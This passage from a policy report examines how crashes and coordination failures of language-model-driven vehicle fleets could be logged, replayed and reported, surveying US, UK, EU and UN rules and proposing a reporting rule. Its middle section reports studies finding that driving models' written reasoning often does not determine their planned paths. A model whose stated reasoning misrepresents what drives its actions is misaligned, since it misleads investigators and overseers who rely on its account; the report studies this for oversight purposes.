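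Engineers can keep the other requests in a batch from affecting a server's response. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35 percent for a system that does this and also accepts a separate seed for each request. Running at 32-bit precision instead takes roughly twice the memory and computing power. Either would be hard to accept for cars that already need several seconds to agree. Logging which requests shared a batch takes fewer resources and lets engineers rebuild the batch later.

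#### What a replay can establish

An inexact replay is still useful because investigators can repeat it. If they replay a decision 1,000 times and the model makes the dangerous choice 30 times, they can estimate that it does so about 3 percent of the time in that situation, with a margin of roughly one percentage point. For a fleet that faces that situation every day, this rate matters more than an exact copy of the original run.

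Investigators can also change one input at a time and rerun the model. If removing a message leads to a safe stop instead of a collision in nearly every run, the message almost certainly contributed to the crash. This works whether or not the model wrote any reasoning, so the inputs and messages are more valuable to an inquiry than the written reasoning.

A negotiation between cars is harder to replay than one car's choice. If a car sends a different message in the replay than it sent on the road, the other cars' recorded replies no longer fit, and investigators have to run those cars' models too. If the models belong to another company, investigators need its cooperation and its logs.

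### How much storage the text needs

Storage is a weak excuse for deleting reasoning text. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens every second without a break, which is generous for cars whose messages may be limited to 18 words. A token of English takes about 4 bytes:

100 tokens per second × 4 bytes × 3,600 seconds = 1,440,000 bytes, or about 1.4 megabytes an hour

One camera recording compressed video at 4 megabits a second produces 1.8 gigabytes an hour, about 1,250 times as much as a text log that grows by about 1.44 megabytes an hour. If all 3,871 vehicles in Waymo's June recall logged text at that rate around the clock, they would produce about 134 gigabytes a day, which would fit on an ordinary laptop.

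A more useful log would include the five most likely tokens at each step and their probabilities, so that investigators could see where the leading options were almost equally likely. At 8 bytes for each of the five, these entries would take up 14.4 megabytes an hour, still less than 1 percent of the size of the video.

Images take up most of the space in a decision log. If a model receives two images a second and each takes 200 kilobytes, they add up to 1.44 gigabytes an hour, a thousand times as much as the text. A company could reasonably keep text and messages for months and images only around unusual events. China already expects some vehicles to store eight hours of continuous data, and eight hours of reasoning text, at 1.44 megabytes an hour, would add less than 12 megabytes. Storage cost is therefore not a convincing reason to delete the text, though companies may have other reasons,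 such as trade secrets or the fear of lawsuits.

### Experiments on driving models

Logging the model's reasoning is worthwhile only if the reasoning has some connection with what the car does. Researchers usually test whether reasoning is faithful by changing it and seeing whether the model's answer changes, or by changing the evidence and seeing whether the reasoning reflects the change. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used the second method on general-purpose models and found that their reasoning did not always reflect the change.

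*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) built a large set of questions, reasoning and plans from recorded driving data, and trained models with and without different kinds of information. The models could plan well without written reasoning, or even without images, but did worse without background facts supplied as text. The paper proposes that the reasoning was "an ancillary byproduct" of training rather than a cause of the plan. The results show that a model can learn to plan without reasoning text, but not that a model which does write such text ignores it.

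In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the written reasoning of four finished models affects the paths they plan. They had each model write its reasoning about a recorded scene, edited the text, and had the model plan a path from the edited version. For example, they changed "nudge left" for a truck on the right into "nudge right" for a truck on the left. They compared each result with the effect of a harmless paraphrase, since any change of wording can shift a path slightly. They also blanked out the cameras to measure how far the path moved.

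The table gives the average shift in the planned path. For the two text edits, the figure is the shift beyond what the paraphrase caused. The last column gives the number of scenes in which the path ended on the side (left or right) named in the model's unedited reasoning. ORION's results come from a different set of scenes.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Path matched the stated side |
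|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | Too few cases |

Reversing the decision in ORION's reasoning changed the car's path no more than paraphrasing it did. An investigator who read ORION's explanation after a crash would therefore have little reason to believe that the explanation had affected the car's path. Alpamayo-1.5's path did depend on the content of its reasoning, but rewriting the decision moved the path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

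AutoVLA's results suggest that a model's reasoning text can describe a maneuver accurately without causing it. On a second set of scenes, the path went the stated way in 187 of 202 cases. Yet deleting the text moved the path much further than rewriting the decision did. The model probably derives both the text and the path from the same scene, with the text having only limited influence on the path.

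Alpamayo-1.5 had the opposite problem. Its path matched the side stated in its text in 46 percent of cases, no better than chance. This matters in practice because Bolt plans to use Alpamayo, though perhaps a different version, in its robotaxis. The test may exaggerate the mismatch because Alpamayo's text often describes a slight nudge within a lane. On a road that bends right, a car can nudge left and still end up to the right of where it started.

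The two Alpamayo versions share a design and differ only in their final training. The newer one, which received additional reinforcement learning, responded more consistently to changes in meaning. One pair of models can't establish a general rule, but this difference suggests that an update can change how far investigators should trust a model's text. Test results from an earlier version may therefore not apply to the version a vehicle was running when it crashed.

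*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could distinguish objects that affect the car from objects that are merely visible. For instance, a green light may be the reason a car proceeds, while a parked van has no effect. The best model answered 70.6 percent of the 7,285 questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered well were not reliably better at predicting how the car's path should change. A comparison of only 13 models could easily miss a moderate relationship, but the result does not support the idea that a good explanation indicates good driving.

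Developers are trying to tie a model's written reasoning more closely to its driving. *WorkDrive* (2026) trains a model on roadwork scenes to write its reasoning, choose one of five steering directions and then predict a path. One aim is to make the path consistent with the reasoning. This could make the text a better description of the maneuver, but AutoVLA's results suggest that consistency alone would not prove the text caused the maneuver. General-purpose models also increasingly solve hard problems without writing out all of their reasoning, so even a complete log of the text may capture less of that reasoning over time.

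### Conventional planners and imperfect text

Companies could fairly object that conventional neural planners don't explain their decisions either. Such a planner turns sensor data into a path through millions of calculations, none of which states in words why the car moved left. California has allowed cars with neural networks on its roads for years without requiring such explanations. Requiring them only for language models would be hard to defend, and it could push companies toward models that produce no written reasoning.

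The objection is weaker for driving systems made of separate modules, because they produce intermediate results that engineers can check. After Cruise's October 2023 crash, for example, investigators could establish that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. *ACAV* (2024) describes a way to automate some of this work. Its developers ran 1,260 simulated tests of Apollo, a modular driving system, and 131 ended in accidents. They used recordings of 110 of those accidents to trace the events that led to the crash. The objection still holds for a single network that goes straight from images to a path, because it produces fewer intermediate results.

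Investigators need the messages that vehicles send each other, whether or not anyone can explain the networks that wrote them. When one car sends a message that it will yield and another acts on it, the exchange is part of what happened, like a radio call between a pilot and a control tower. A conventional planner that drives alone sends no such messages, so its record has no comparable gap.

Reasoning text can also help an inquiry without being fully faithful. Manalu and colleagues digitally removed 425 objects that three of the models had given as reasons for a maneuver, such as a stopped truck, and ran the models again. The new reasoning no longer treated the removed objects as present, but the path did not always follow the new explanation. The text therefore seems to be better evidence of what a model detected than of why the car moved. The test can't show how often a model overlooks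 objects that are present, but if the text omitted a pedestrian in plain view, investigators would at least have a reason to check.

Crash investigators already work with evidence of this quality. Drivers often misremember why they braked or swerved, but investigators still take their statements and compare them with skid marks and video. They could treat a model's text the same way, as a lead to test by replay. Waymo's recall report left open whether its cars had overlooked the freeway construction zones or misjudged their priorities. If an onboard model had described the scene in a saved log, a mention of the lane closure would have been a reason to examine the car's priorities first, while a description that left out the cones would have pointed to its perception.

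## Crash and incident reporting rules outside the California DMV

Investigators can ask for a decision log only once they know something went wrong. The California DMV's reports would miss many coordination failures, but other regulators collect reports on crashes, passenger service and AI models.

### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order on June 29, 2021. It went to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. Manufacturers already filed quarterly early-warning reports, but NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that these do not identify vehicles with automated driving. They also cover a death only if a third party has alleged a defect.

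NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to crashes on public roads in which automated driving was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Under the order, a vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything, if its steering, braking or "other operational performance" contributed. In an invented example, ten robotaxis drive the wrong way down a one-way street. The operator must report a crash if an oncoming driver swerves into a parked car and does $3,000 of damage, but has nothing to report if every oncoming driver swerves safely.

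The deadlines run from the day a company learns of a crash. The current version, which took effect on June 16, 2025, relaxed several of them:

| Crash involving automated driving | 2021 terms | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | 1 day, with an update after 10 days | 5 days |
| Airbag deployment or a towed vehicle | 1 day (later 5) | 5 days |
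| Other property damage | Monthly, for every crash | Monthly, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| No crashes that month | Monthly statement that there were none | Nothing |

NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, even though the agency often did not begin its follow-up for several days. That reasoning is sensible for a regulator that studies individual crashes, but four more days could matter if every car in a fleet runs the same faulty software. NHTSA does say that most companies contact it directly after an especially serious crash.

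Consumer Reports, a consumer research and advocacy group, complained that the 2025 version removed some reports and did little about underreporting. Underreporting is worst for privately owned cars, whose makers may never hear about a crash. A robotaxi operator has much less excuse because it has a constant data link to its vehicles.

In May 2026, after receiving 14 comments, NHTSA decided to keep the order as it was. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it rejected requests to add near misses, fleet mileage and independent verification. It argued that near-miss reports would increase the burden on companies and that verification would delay the first report of a crash. The delay argument is persuasive, but it does not rule out checking a sample of reports later. The burden argument is weaker for events a car can detect by itself, such as the hard braking that California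 now counts.

The order lasts until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. Congress is moving slowly on a replacement. A House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 to 11 in February 2026, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that by June, the House Energy and Commerce Committee had passed a broader motor-vehicle bill without major provisions on autonomous vehicles.

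### What the federal files contain

NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets every month, which is far better than California's uncertain arrangements for its new reports. But several rows in the spreadsheet can describe the same crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) started with 3,773 filings on automated driving, covering crashes up to August 2026. Removing superseded versions, crashes in parking lots and cases where the system was not confirmed to be on left 3,031 reports of 2,668 separate incidents.

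NHTSA estimates that it will receive about 5,425 automated-driving crash reports a year. That is more than the total filings Jang found for five years, so the estimate is probably a generous allowance for paperwork. The California State Assembly counted 927 crashes in the twelve months before its June 2026 hearing. It also counted 218 crashes with injuries since 2021, seven of them serious, and two deaths.

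Most of the crashes are minor. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, used the files to compare driverless vehicles with human drivers. IIHS (2026) told NHTSA that it had to exclude 25 percent of the unique records because the event was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there was no crash. It judged 78 percent of the remaining crashes less severe than those people usually report to the police.

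Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was within its approved operating conditions, and the narrative. NHTSA also withholds exact dates and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number. IIHS objected that companies had redacted entire narratives, and asked NHTSA to stop allowing it. Such redactions would be a serious loss in reports of coordination failures, because the narrative is the natural place to describe the messages the vehicles exchanged.

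The public narratives also have gaps. Jang found that at least 18 of 241 narratives about crashes with a recorded injury did not mention the injury, and at least 20 of 112 about crashes with a deployed airbag did not mention the airbag. Jang also used a language model to determine from the narratives which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle hit the other vehicle, but the model's output matched in only 7. Jang attributes this to the way operators framed the events. The model may also have made mistakes, but the same framing could mislead a regulator who relies on company narratives.

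Operators also fill in the form differently. When nobody on board is in control of the car, Waymo enters "None" as the driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selected only the "None" entries from 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company, and might mistake them for all the incidents in the driverless industry.

The files don't include mileage, so they can't show how often a company crashes per mile. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes watching for incidents from comparing the safety of systems. Of the 2,450 incidents Jang kept for analysis, 828 happened from 2021 to 2024 and 1,622 after that. Fleets grew quickly in that period, and the data reported under the order can't separate the effect of that growth from a change in safety.

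Researchers can still compare types of crash. Jang looked at rear-end collisions that caused an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. Driverless vehicles rear-ended others about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended, while for human drivers the two numbers were equal. The result could make driverless vehicles look safer than they are if they brake abruptly and so get hit more often. The finding is still useful, and researchers could not have reached it from California's disengagement counts.

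### Investigations and a failure without crashes

The order is meant mainly to help NHTSA find defects, and it has had some success. NHTSA says that reports on Level 2 driver-assistance systems have informed "numerous" investigations. In October 2024, for example, the agency opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving after identifying four reported crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian.

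Waymo's school bus incidents show the limits of a reporting rule that depends on crashes. Its robotaxis drove past stopped buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin, and the company recalled its software in December 2025. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the repair. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles.

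Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so the crash order would not have required the company to report the incidents in that filing, even though passing a stopped school bus can kill a child. A fleet whose cars misinterpreted one another's messages could likewise drive dangerously many times before it had to file its first federal crash report.

### Fleets that license a model

A fleet operator named in NHTSA's crash reporting order would have to report crashes even if it licensed its language model from another company. The duty covers every vehicle with automated driving that the operator runs, regardless of who wrote the software. The order currently names 106 companies, and NHTSA expects to add about four a year. A new company has no duty under the order until NHTSA serves the order on it.

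The supplier's duty to report is less certain. The order defines vehicle equipment to include automated-driving software "used to control or operate a motor vehicle", even if the software is not installed in the car, which could cover a language model that directs cars from a data center. But NHTSA would also have to name the supplier in the order. Since 2025, a supplier need not report a crash that the operator has already reported, unless the supplier has materially different information.

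If the supplier's records show that its model sent a false warning just before a crash, and the operator's report mentions only sudden braking, the supplier surely has different information. But its duty begins only when it learns of the crash, and it may not know that there was one. The order also sets no minimum period for keeping prompts or messages. NHTSA can ask for them when it investigates, but the supplier may have deleted them by then.

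### Passenger-service reports to the CPUC

The CPUC's quarterly reports are organized around passenger service rather than individual crashes. Companies in its autonomous-vehicle programs file data on trips, collisions and complaints, and the commission publishes the files with redactions. Robotaxi Tracker's *Waymo 2025 deployment data*, an independent summary of these files, shows about 3.9 million trip requests in the last quarter of 2025, of which Waymo fulfilled 95.5 percent. It lists 266 collisions for that quarter, or 7.1 per 100,000 completed trips.

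The trip counts, which the federal files lack, let readers calculate collisions per trip, though that rate can rise simply because trips get longer. The files with these counts also link collisions to census tracts. In that quarter, 191 of the 1,796 tracts Waymo served had at least one collision. Their fields on injury severity are heavily redacted, so the federal files are the better source for that.

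Complaints may be the most useful part of the CPUC data for identifying coordination failures. Waymo's data showed 13 complaints for every 100,000 trips. A passenger whose car drives the wrong way down a street may complain even if nobody is hurt, so the complaint data could include events that crash reports would miss. But empty cars have no passengers to complain, and a quarterly count does not show what caused the complaints.

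An operator that licenses its model must still file these reports, because the duty to file comes from providing the passenger service. They would not cover a fleet of freight trucks, and they leave out Tesla's charter rides.

### Britain's penalties for withholding information

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company can commit a crime if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds such information. This applies to the "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for how a vehicle drives, and to the licensed operator required for journeys where nobody on board is in charge. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

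The offense of withholding information is the more valuable addition, because Cruise's case centered on what the company had left out. Under the British act, prosecutors could bring a case over an omitted fact, such as one car having sent another a false message.

The act also provides for inspectors who, like air-accident investigators, examine incidents to learn how to prevent them, not to assign blame. They can enter premises and seize evidence. Companies may be more candid with an inspector who is not deciding whether to suspend their permit.

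The entity would still be responsible if it licensed a model, because it answers for the driving as a whole. The model's supplier would have this duty only if it also became the authorized entity or the operator.

These provisions will not work as a reporting system until the government writes regulations on what companies report and when. In June 2025 it said it aimed to put the act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services from spring 2026. The act requires the government to publish a yearly report on how authorized vehicles perform, but not each company's incident reports.

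### UN and EU vehicle rules

The UN's Regulation No. 185, adopted in June 2026, uses type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before the manufacturer sells it. The manufacturer must then monitor the automated system in service and report safety-relevant events to that authority, serious ones sooner and the rest in periodic summaries. The reports go to regulators, not the public. New UN regulations usually take effect about six months after the UN notifies member countries, so No. 185 will probably not apply before early 2027.

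The EU already imposes similar reporting duties under Regulation 2022/1426, its type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Reportable events include communication problems and a vehicle's failure to reach a safe stop. The communication category comes closer to covering failures between vehicles than anything on California's forms, although it might not cover a message that arrives on time but misleads the receiving car.

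A manufacturer still has these duties if it buys its onboard model from a supplier, because the approval covers the complete driving system. The rules are weaker when a separate fleet operator buys approved cars and adds its own language-model dispatcher, because the manufacturer may not know what instructions the cars receive, and the dispatcher may not be part of the approved design.

### The EU AI Act

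The EU's AI Act has the strongest logging rules of any regime discussed here, but they do not apply directly to approved vehicles. Systems that the act classes as high-risk must log events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act leaves type-approved vehicles to EU vehicle rules. When the European Commission writes new vehicle rules, it must take the act's technical requirements into account. These include automatic logging but not the duty to report serious incidents. A logging requirement could therefore apply later to cars with onboard language models, but only if the Commission adds one to vehicle law.

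A central dispatcher might fall under the act sooner. The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic. A regulator could argue that a model directing 5,000 cars through a city fits that description. The operator could reply that it manages only its own cars and that the city manages traffic. If the regulator won, an operator that licensed the model would have to keep the logs it controls and tell the provider about serious incidents.

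The act originally set August 2, 2026, for the listed high-risk uses and August 2, 2027, for AI in regulated products. Amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 move those dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, at the latest.

Since August 2025, a separate rule has required companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This rule could cover a supplier that the vehicle rules miss, but it may not cover a small model trained to imitate a large one, the kind Waymo puts in its cars.

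### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The definition covers only catastrophic harm, certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer, and deaths or injuries caused by stolen or altered model weights or by loss of control of a model. If a robotaxi's model misreads a message and the car hits a cyclist, the developer could reasonably conclude that the model made a mistake but that nobody lost control of it. The developer would then have nothing to report.

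A fleet operator that licenses such a model has no duty under SB 53, because it did not train the model. The law also exempts the incident reports from public records requests. From 2027, the emergency office must publish yearly summaries, but these will omit identifying details and are unlikely to help another operator avoid the same fault.

### What the other rules add to California's

| Regime | Crash severity | Liability for false statements | Independent investigation | Log retention |
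|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Federal order** | Detailed | Civil penalties of up to $27,874 a day per violation | None under the order, though NHTSA can investigate | No minimum |
| **CPUC reports** | Collected, but heavily redacted | Fines | None | None for model logs |
| **Britain** | Awaiting regulations | Criminal, including for withheld information | Dedicated inspectors | Awaiting regulations |
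| **UN regulation** | Serious events | Left to each country | Left to each country | Recorder data, with no listed field for model messages |
| **EU AI Act** | Serious incidents | Fines | Government authorities | At least six months, but not directly for approved vehicles |
| **SB 53** | Only in narrowly defined incidents | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers | None | None for fleet logs |

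California's DMV already receives the federal crash forms, so it has their information on severity. Britain's inspectors and its offense of withholding information would add more, since both address disclosure failures that California has already experienced. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would fill the retention gap, but California would have to apply it to vehicles, which the EU has not yet done.

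None of these regimes fully covers failures in fleets that license their language model from another company. The operator knows that a car drove dangerously, but the supplier may hold the only record of what the model received and wrote. Vehicle rules mostly require the operator or manufacturer to report, while SB 53 requires the model's developer to. If neither company has to share its information with the other, both can file truthful reports, or correctly file none, without anyone learning why the car failed.

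## What a reporting rule for language-model fleets would have to require

A reporting rule has to make companies combine their records when each holds only part of the information. Some of California's 2026 regulations would work unchanged for LLM-coordinated fleets, such as the standard electronic forms and the duty to file even in a month with nothing to report. Researchers who study AI incidents have proposed other parts of the rule, mostly about what to record from the model. Neither source deals properly with a failure spread across several vehicles, so the rest of the rule has to be inferred.

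### Proposals for reporting AI incidents

The most detailed proposal is *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). Agents here are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers or payment accounts. The paper sorts the causes of incidents into three groups, and one incident can involve all three. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including the ordinary code around the model. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available at the time. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting.

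Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should report from what it should keep for investigators. The report would include the exact version of the model and system, settings such as the temperature and random seed, a description of the agent's tools, and redacted logs. The company would keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, with times and locations, along with a list of changes to each version and a record of what each tool did, including any errors. In a car, the radio link and the steering controller would count as tools.

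This division suits vehicle fleets, because a regulator may need all the messages from one intersection but does not need every message from every street. The paper also repeats a warning about broad categories. Two crashes of the same autonomous vehicle caused similar harm, but one involved unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A coarse classification could assign both the same cause, and engineers would learn little from it.

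The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 criteria are broader and less technical, covering what happened, who was harmed and how badly, the industry, and the system's data, model and task. The OECD classifies an event as an incident if it causes harm, and as a hazard if it could plausibly lead to an incident. A failed negotiation that blocks a street without hurting anyone would often be only a hazard, so a fleet rule has to cover hazards too.

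*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes between reconstructing a single incident and looking for patterns across many. Fleets need both, so a rule would have to require logs for reconstructing incidents, and shared categories and version numbers for finding patterns. The paper also cautions that collecting information does not reduce risk by itself, which fits California's experience with eleven years of disengagement reports.

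### An outline of the rule

In this table, "inference" marks parts that come from neither California's rules nor the researchers' proposals. Those parts are based on what California's forms have left out and on how negotiations fail in simulators. The thresholds are starting points that a regulator would need to test.

| Part | Requirement | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| **Triggers** | Report certain stops, hard braking, failed negotiations and wrong turns, even if no person takes over | Braking threshold: existing law. Others: inference |
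| **Unit of reporting** | One report per fleet event, listing every vehicle involved | Inference |
| **Exposure** | Miles, negotiations attempted and the number of vehicles in each | Miles: existing law. Negotiations: inference |
| **Causes** | A fixed list that allows several causes, or "not determinable" with a reason | Fixed list: existing law. Several causes: researchers. "Not determinable": inference |
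| **Logs** | Six months for messages and model records, three years after an event | Three years for crash sensor data: existing law. Complete model logs: researchers. Six months for fleets: inference |
| **Deadlines** | 24 hours for serious events, monthly for the rest | Monthly reports from test fleets: existing law. Others: inference |
| **Audits** | Random checks of events the company did not report | Inference |
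| **Publication** | A monthly public file | Partial release: researchers. Monthly file: inference |

### Which events to report

A company can detect many failures without anyone taking the wheel. To get a driverless testing permit, it must already certify that it continuously monitors each car's status and communication link, under the California DMV's testing rules. Four triggers could build on that monitoring:

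- A vehicle stands in an active lane for at least two minutes while a negotiation or a request for help remains unresolved.
- A vehicle brakes harder than California's existing threshold, on any road, within ten seconds of acting on a message.
- Vehicles go ahead with a plan that failed their own system's test for agreement.
- The company learns, from any source, that a vehicle followed a message or instruction into a closed road, an oncoming lane or another prohibited place.

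The last trigger would cover a dispatcher that sends ten robotaxis the wrong way down a street, if someone notices the error. Judging by CoLMIN's tests, the third trigger would apply often, so companies should report these cases as a monthly total unless another trigger also applies.

A fleet event would include every vehicle that joined the same negotiation, received the same faulty instruction or failed because of the same fault, however far apart the vehicles were. Because a company may not recognize a shared fault at first, it would file a single report whenever five or more vehicles in one city met a reporting trigger within ten minutes. It could split the report later if it explained why.

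Under this approach, the San Francisco blackout would have produced one report listing the stops that met the trigger, instead of about 64 unconnected entries. But a single event can look minor in a yearly count, so the published figures should also include the number of vehicles involved and the total minutes of blocked traffic.

### Counting negotiations as well as miles

Miles are a poor measure of how often coordination could have failed. Suppose two fleets each drive a million miles. The first negotiates 200,000 times and has 40 failures, while the second negotiates 10,000 times and has 10 failures. The first fleet has four times as many failures per mile, but it fails in only one of every 5,000 negotiations, compared with one in 1,000 for the second.

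Companies would need a common definition of an attempt, because otherwise they could lower their reported failure rate by counting each round of messages as a new attempt. An attempt should begin when one vehicle first contacts another about a particular conflict and end when the vehicles have passed each other or stopped negotiating.

Companies should report negotiation attempts by group size, because larger groups have a harder task. Among *n* vehicles, n(n − 1)/2 pairs could misunderstand each other, which is one pair for two cars and six for four. Companies that use a central dispatcher should also report how many requests it received in its busiest minute and how many it could have handled, since overload came on quickly during the blackout.

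### Causes and logs

California's current list of causes has one software category and one for lost communication. A fleet rule would add these:

- a late or lost message
- a false message
- different readings of the same message
- no agreement in time
- an agreement that a vehicle could not carry out
- a wrong instruction from a dispatcher
- an overloaded dispatcher or remote-assistance team

A company would choose every cause that applied. It could also choose "not determinable", which the current list does not offer. Without that option, a company with no evidence has to guess, and its guess enters the statistics as a finding. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, similarly requires the chain of events only "as far as it is reconstructable".

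Companies could easily abuse an option to report a failure's cause as undetermined, so they would have to give a reason. The reason might be that nobody recorded the messages, someone deleted them, another company withheld them, or the full log did not show the cause. Only the last reflects a real limit of the technology. "Still under investigation" would be a separate answer that expires after 60 days.

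Ezell and colleagues recommend a default storage period for logs that companies extend when needed for an investigation, with longer periods for riskier uses. They note that the AI company Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. That would be too short here, because the log of a failure on October 1 would be deleted before the regulator read about it in a report due in mid-November. Six months, the minimum in the EU's AI Act, would give the regulator time to ask questions.

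A company could delete camera images, which raise more privacy concerns, after 24 hours if no fleet event had occurred. After a fleet event, it would have to keep all data for three years, as California already requires for sensor data from crashes. This would include data from the dispatcher and from vehicles that only sent a message and drove on.

The log would need to record when each message was sent and when it arrived, using clocks that agree to within a tenth of a second. If two cars' clocks are two seconds apart, investigators cannot show that a message was two seconds late. The log would also include any reasoning text the model wrote, or a note that it wrote none. The rule should not require models to write such text, because it may not reflect how they reached their decisions.

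### Deadlines, audits and publication

A company should notify the regulator within 24 hours of any event that involves at least ten vehicles, obstructs an emergency vehicle, or puts a car in an oncoming lane or on a closed road. This first notice would contain only facts, such as the time, place and vehicles involved, so the company would not have to guess at a cause. California already uses a 24-hour deadline for police notices marked as urgent. Companies could report other events monthly, for paid services as well as test fleets, and follow up with the cause within 60 days.

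The California DMV's deployment rules already allow it to suspend a deployment permit over "incorrect or misleading information" in any submission, including routine data. It is much harder for the department to discover that a report is misleading. An auditor chosen by the department could take a random sample of the unreported stops and braking events in the company's raw logs and check whether the company should have reported them.

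The auditor's random sample of unreported events need not be large. If 5 percent of those events should have been reported, the chance that a sample of 60 would contain none of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. If only 1 percent should have been reported, the auditor would need a sample of about 300 for the same confidence. This method depends on complete logs, so the auditor should compare them with independent sources such as 911 calls and mobile network records.

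The company would also sign each report under penalty of perjury. The California DMV already requires that signature on the documents that identify a company's test vehicles, but the sections of its regulations on monthly reports do not require it. A testing permit costs $3,600 for two years, plus small charges for larger fleets. These fees would not pay for a serious audit, so the legislature would have to allow higher ones or provide the money itself.

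Publication should be automatic. When the California DMV proposed immobilization reports in April 2025, it expected frequent data to "increase public transparency", but the final rules do not guarantee publication. A monthly file could list each event's time, approximate location, number of vehicles, duration, cause and software version. The department already collects the version when a company applies for a testing permit, but acknowledges that this information will soon be out of date. A fleet report would give the version running at the time of the event. The public file could replace the version's name with a permanent code, so readers could see which failures involved the same software without learning anything else about it.

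### Who would report what

California places its reporting duties on the "manufacturer", meaning a company that builds autonomous vehicles or installs the technology in them. In April 2025 the California DMV proposed adding related business entities to the definition, so that a manufacturer would also have to report operations it conducted through them. After comments from stakeholders, the DMV returned to the existing definition, and the final rules leave affiliates out of it. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025), from that December, still mentions submissions from "manufacturers and affiliates".

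A company that runs its dispatcher through a sister company therefore has a better argument for leaving the dispatcher's failures out of its reports. The broader draft would have weakened that argument, but it probably would not have covered an independent model supplier whose only tie to the manufacturer is a contract.

The existing provision closest to a reporting duty for suppliers covers an "automated driving system service", in which one company provides a complete driving system for someone else's vehicle. The provider must report immobilizations after it receives notice of them. A language model that only writes messages or assigns routes is not a complete driving system, so its supplier would probably have no such duty.

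A fleet rule could divide the work this way:

| Company | Records to keep | Duties after an event |
|---|---|---|
| **Fleet operator** | Messages, instructions, requests for help and the number of negotiations | File the single report and notify the other companies within 24 hours |
| **Vehicle maker** | Sensor data, planned paths and controller commands | Within five days, report whether the vehicle received the command and carried it out |
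| **Model supplier** | Model versions, settings, inputs, outputs and server records | Save the records on notice and warn the regulator if other customers could have the same fault |

A company with more than one role would have the duties of each. The operator would be responsible for the whole report, so it could not blame a gap on a supplier it had chosen. The supplier could send sensitive records straight to the regulator, without showing them to an operator that might later become a competitor. The supplier would also have to keep a working copy of each retired version for three years, so that investigators could replay its decisions.

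The DMV may have no direct authority over a model supplier in another state, but it could issue permits only to companies whose supplier contracts include these duties. Some suppliers would refuse, and California fleets would then have to do without their models. That is a real drawback, but without the requirement a fleet could put hundreds of cars under the control of a model that nobody could examine after a failure. If the operator does not hold the permit, the legislature might also have to give the DMV authority over operators.

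### Four cars at a crossing

In this invented example, four driverless robotaxis approach a crossing at 5:42 p.m. on October 6, 2026, and set their crossing order as A, B, C, D. Cars C and D wait on opposite sides, each 40 meters from the center. A and B cross and drive away. B then sends C a message that the way is clear, but it takes 2.4 seconds to arrive. C's software discards messages more than 2 seconds old, so C keeps waiting, and D keeps waiting for C. The two cars block their lanes for nine minutes, until a remote driver moves them.

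On California's current form, the company would make two entries:

| Field | Car C | Car D |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | October 6, 17:42 | October 6, 17:42 |
| Location | Recorded | Same latitude, 0.0009° farther east |
| Vehicle identification number | C's number | D's number |
| Speed limit | 11.2 meters per second (25 mph) | 11.2 meters per second |
| Minutes before a human drove it | 9 | 9 |
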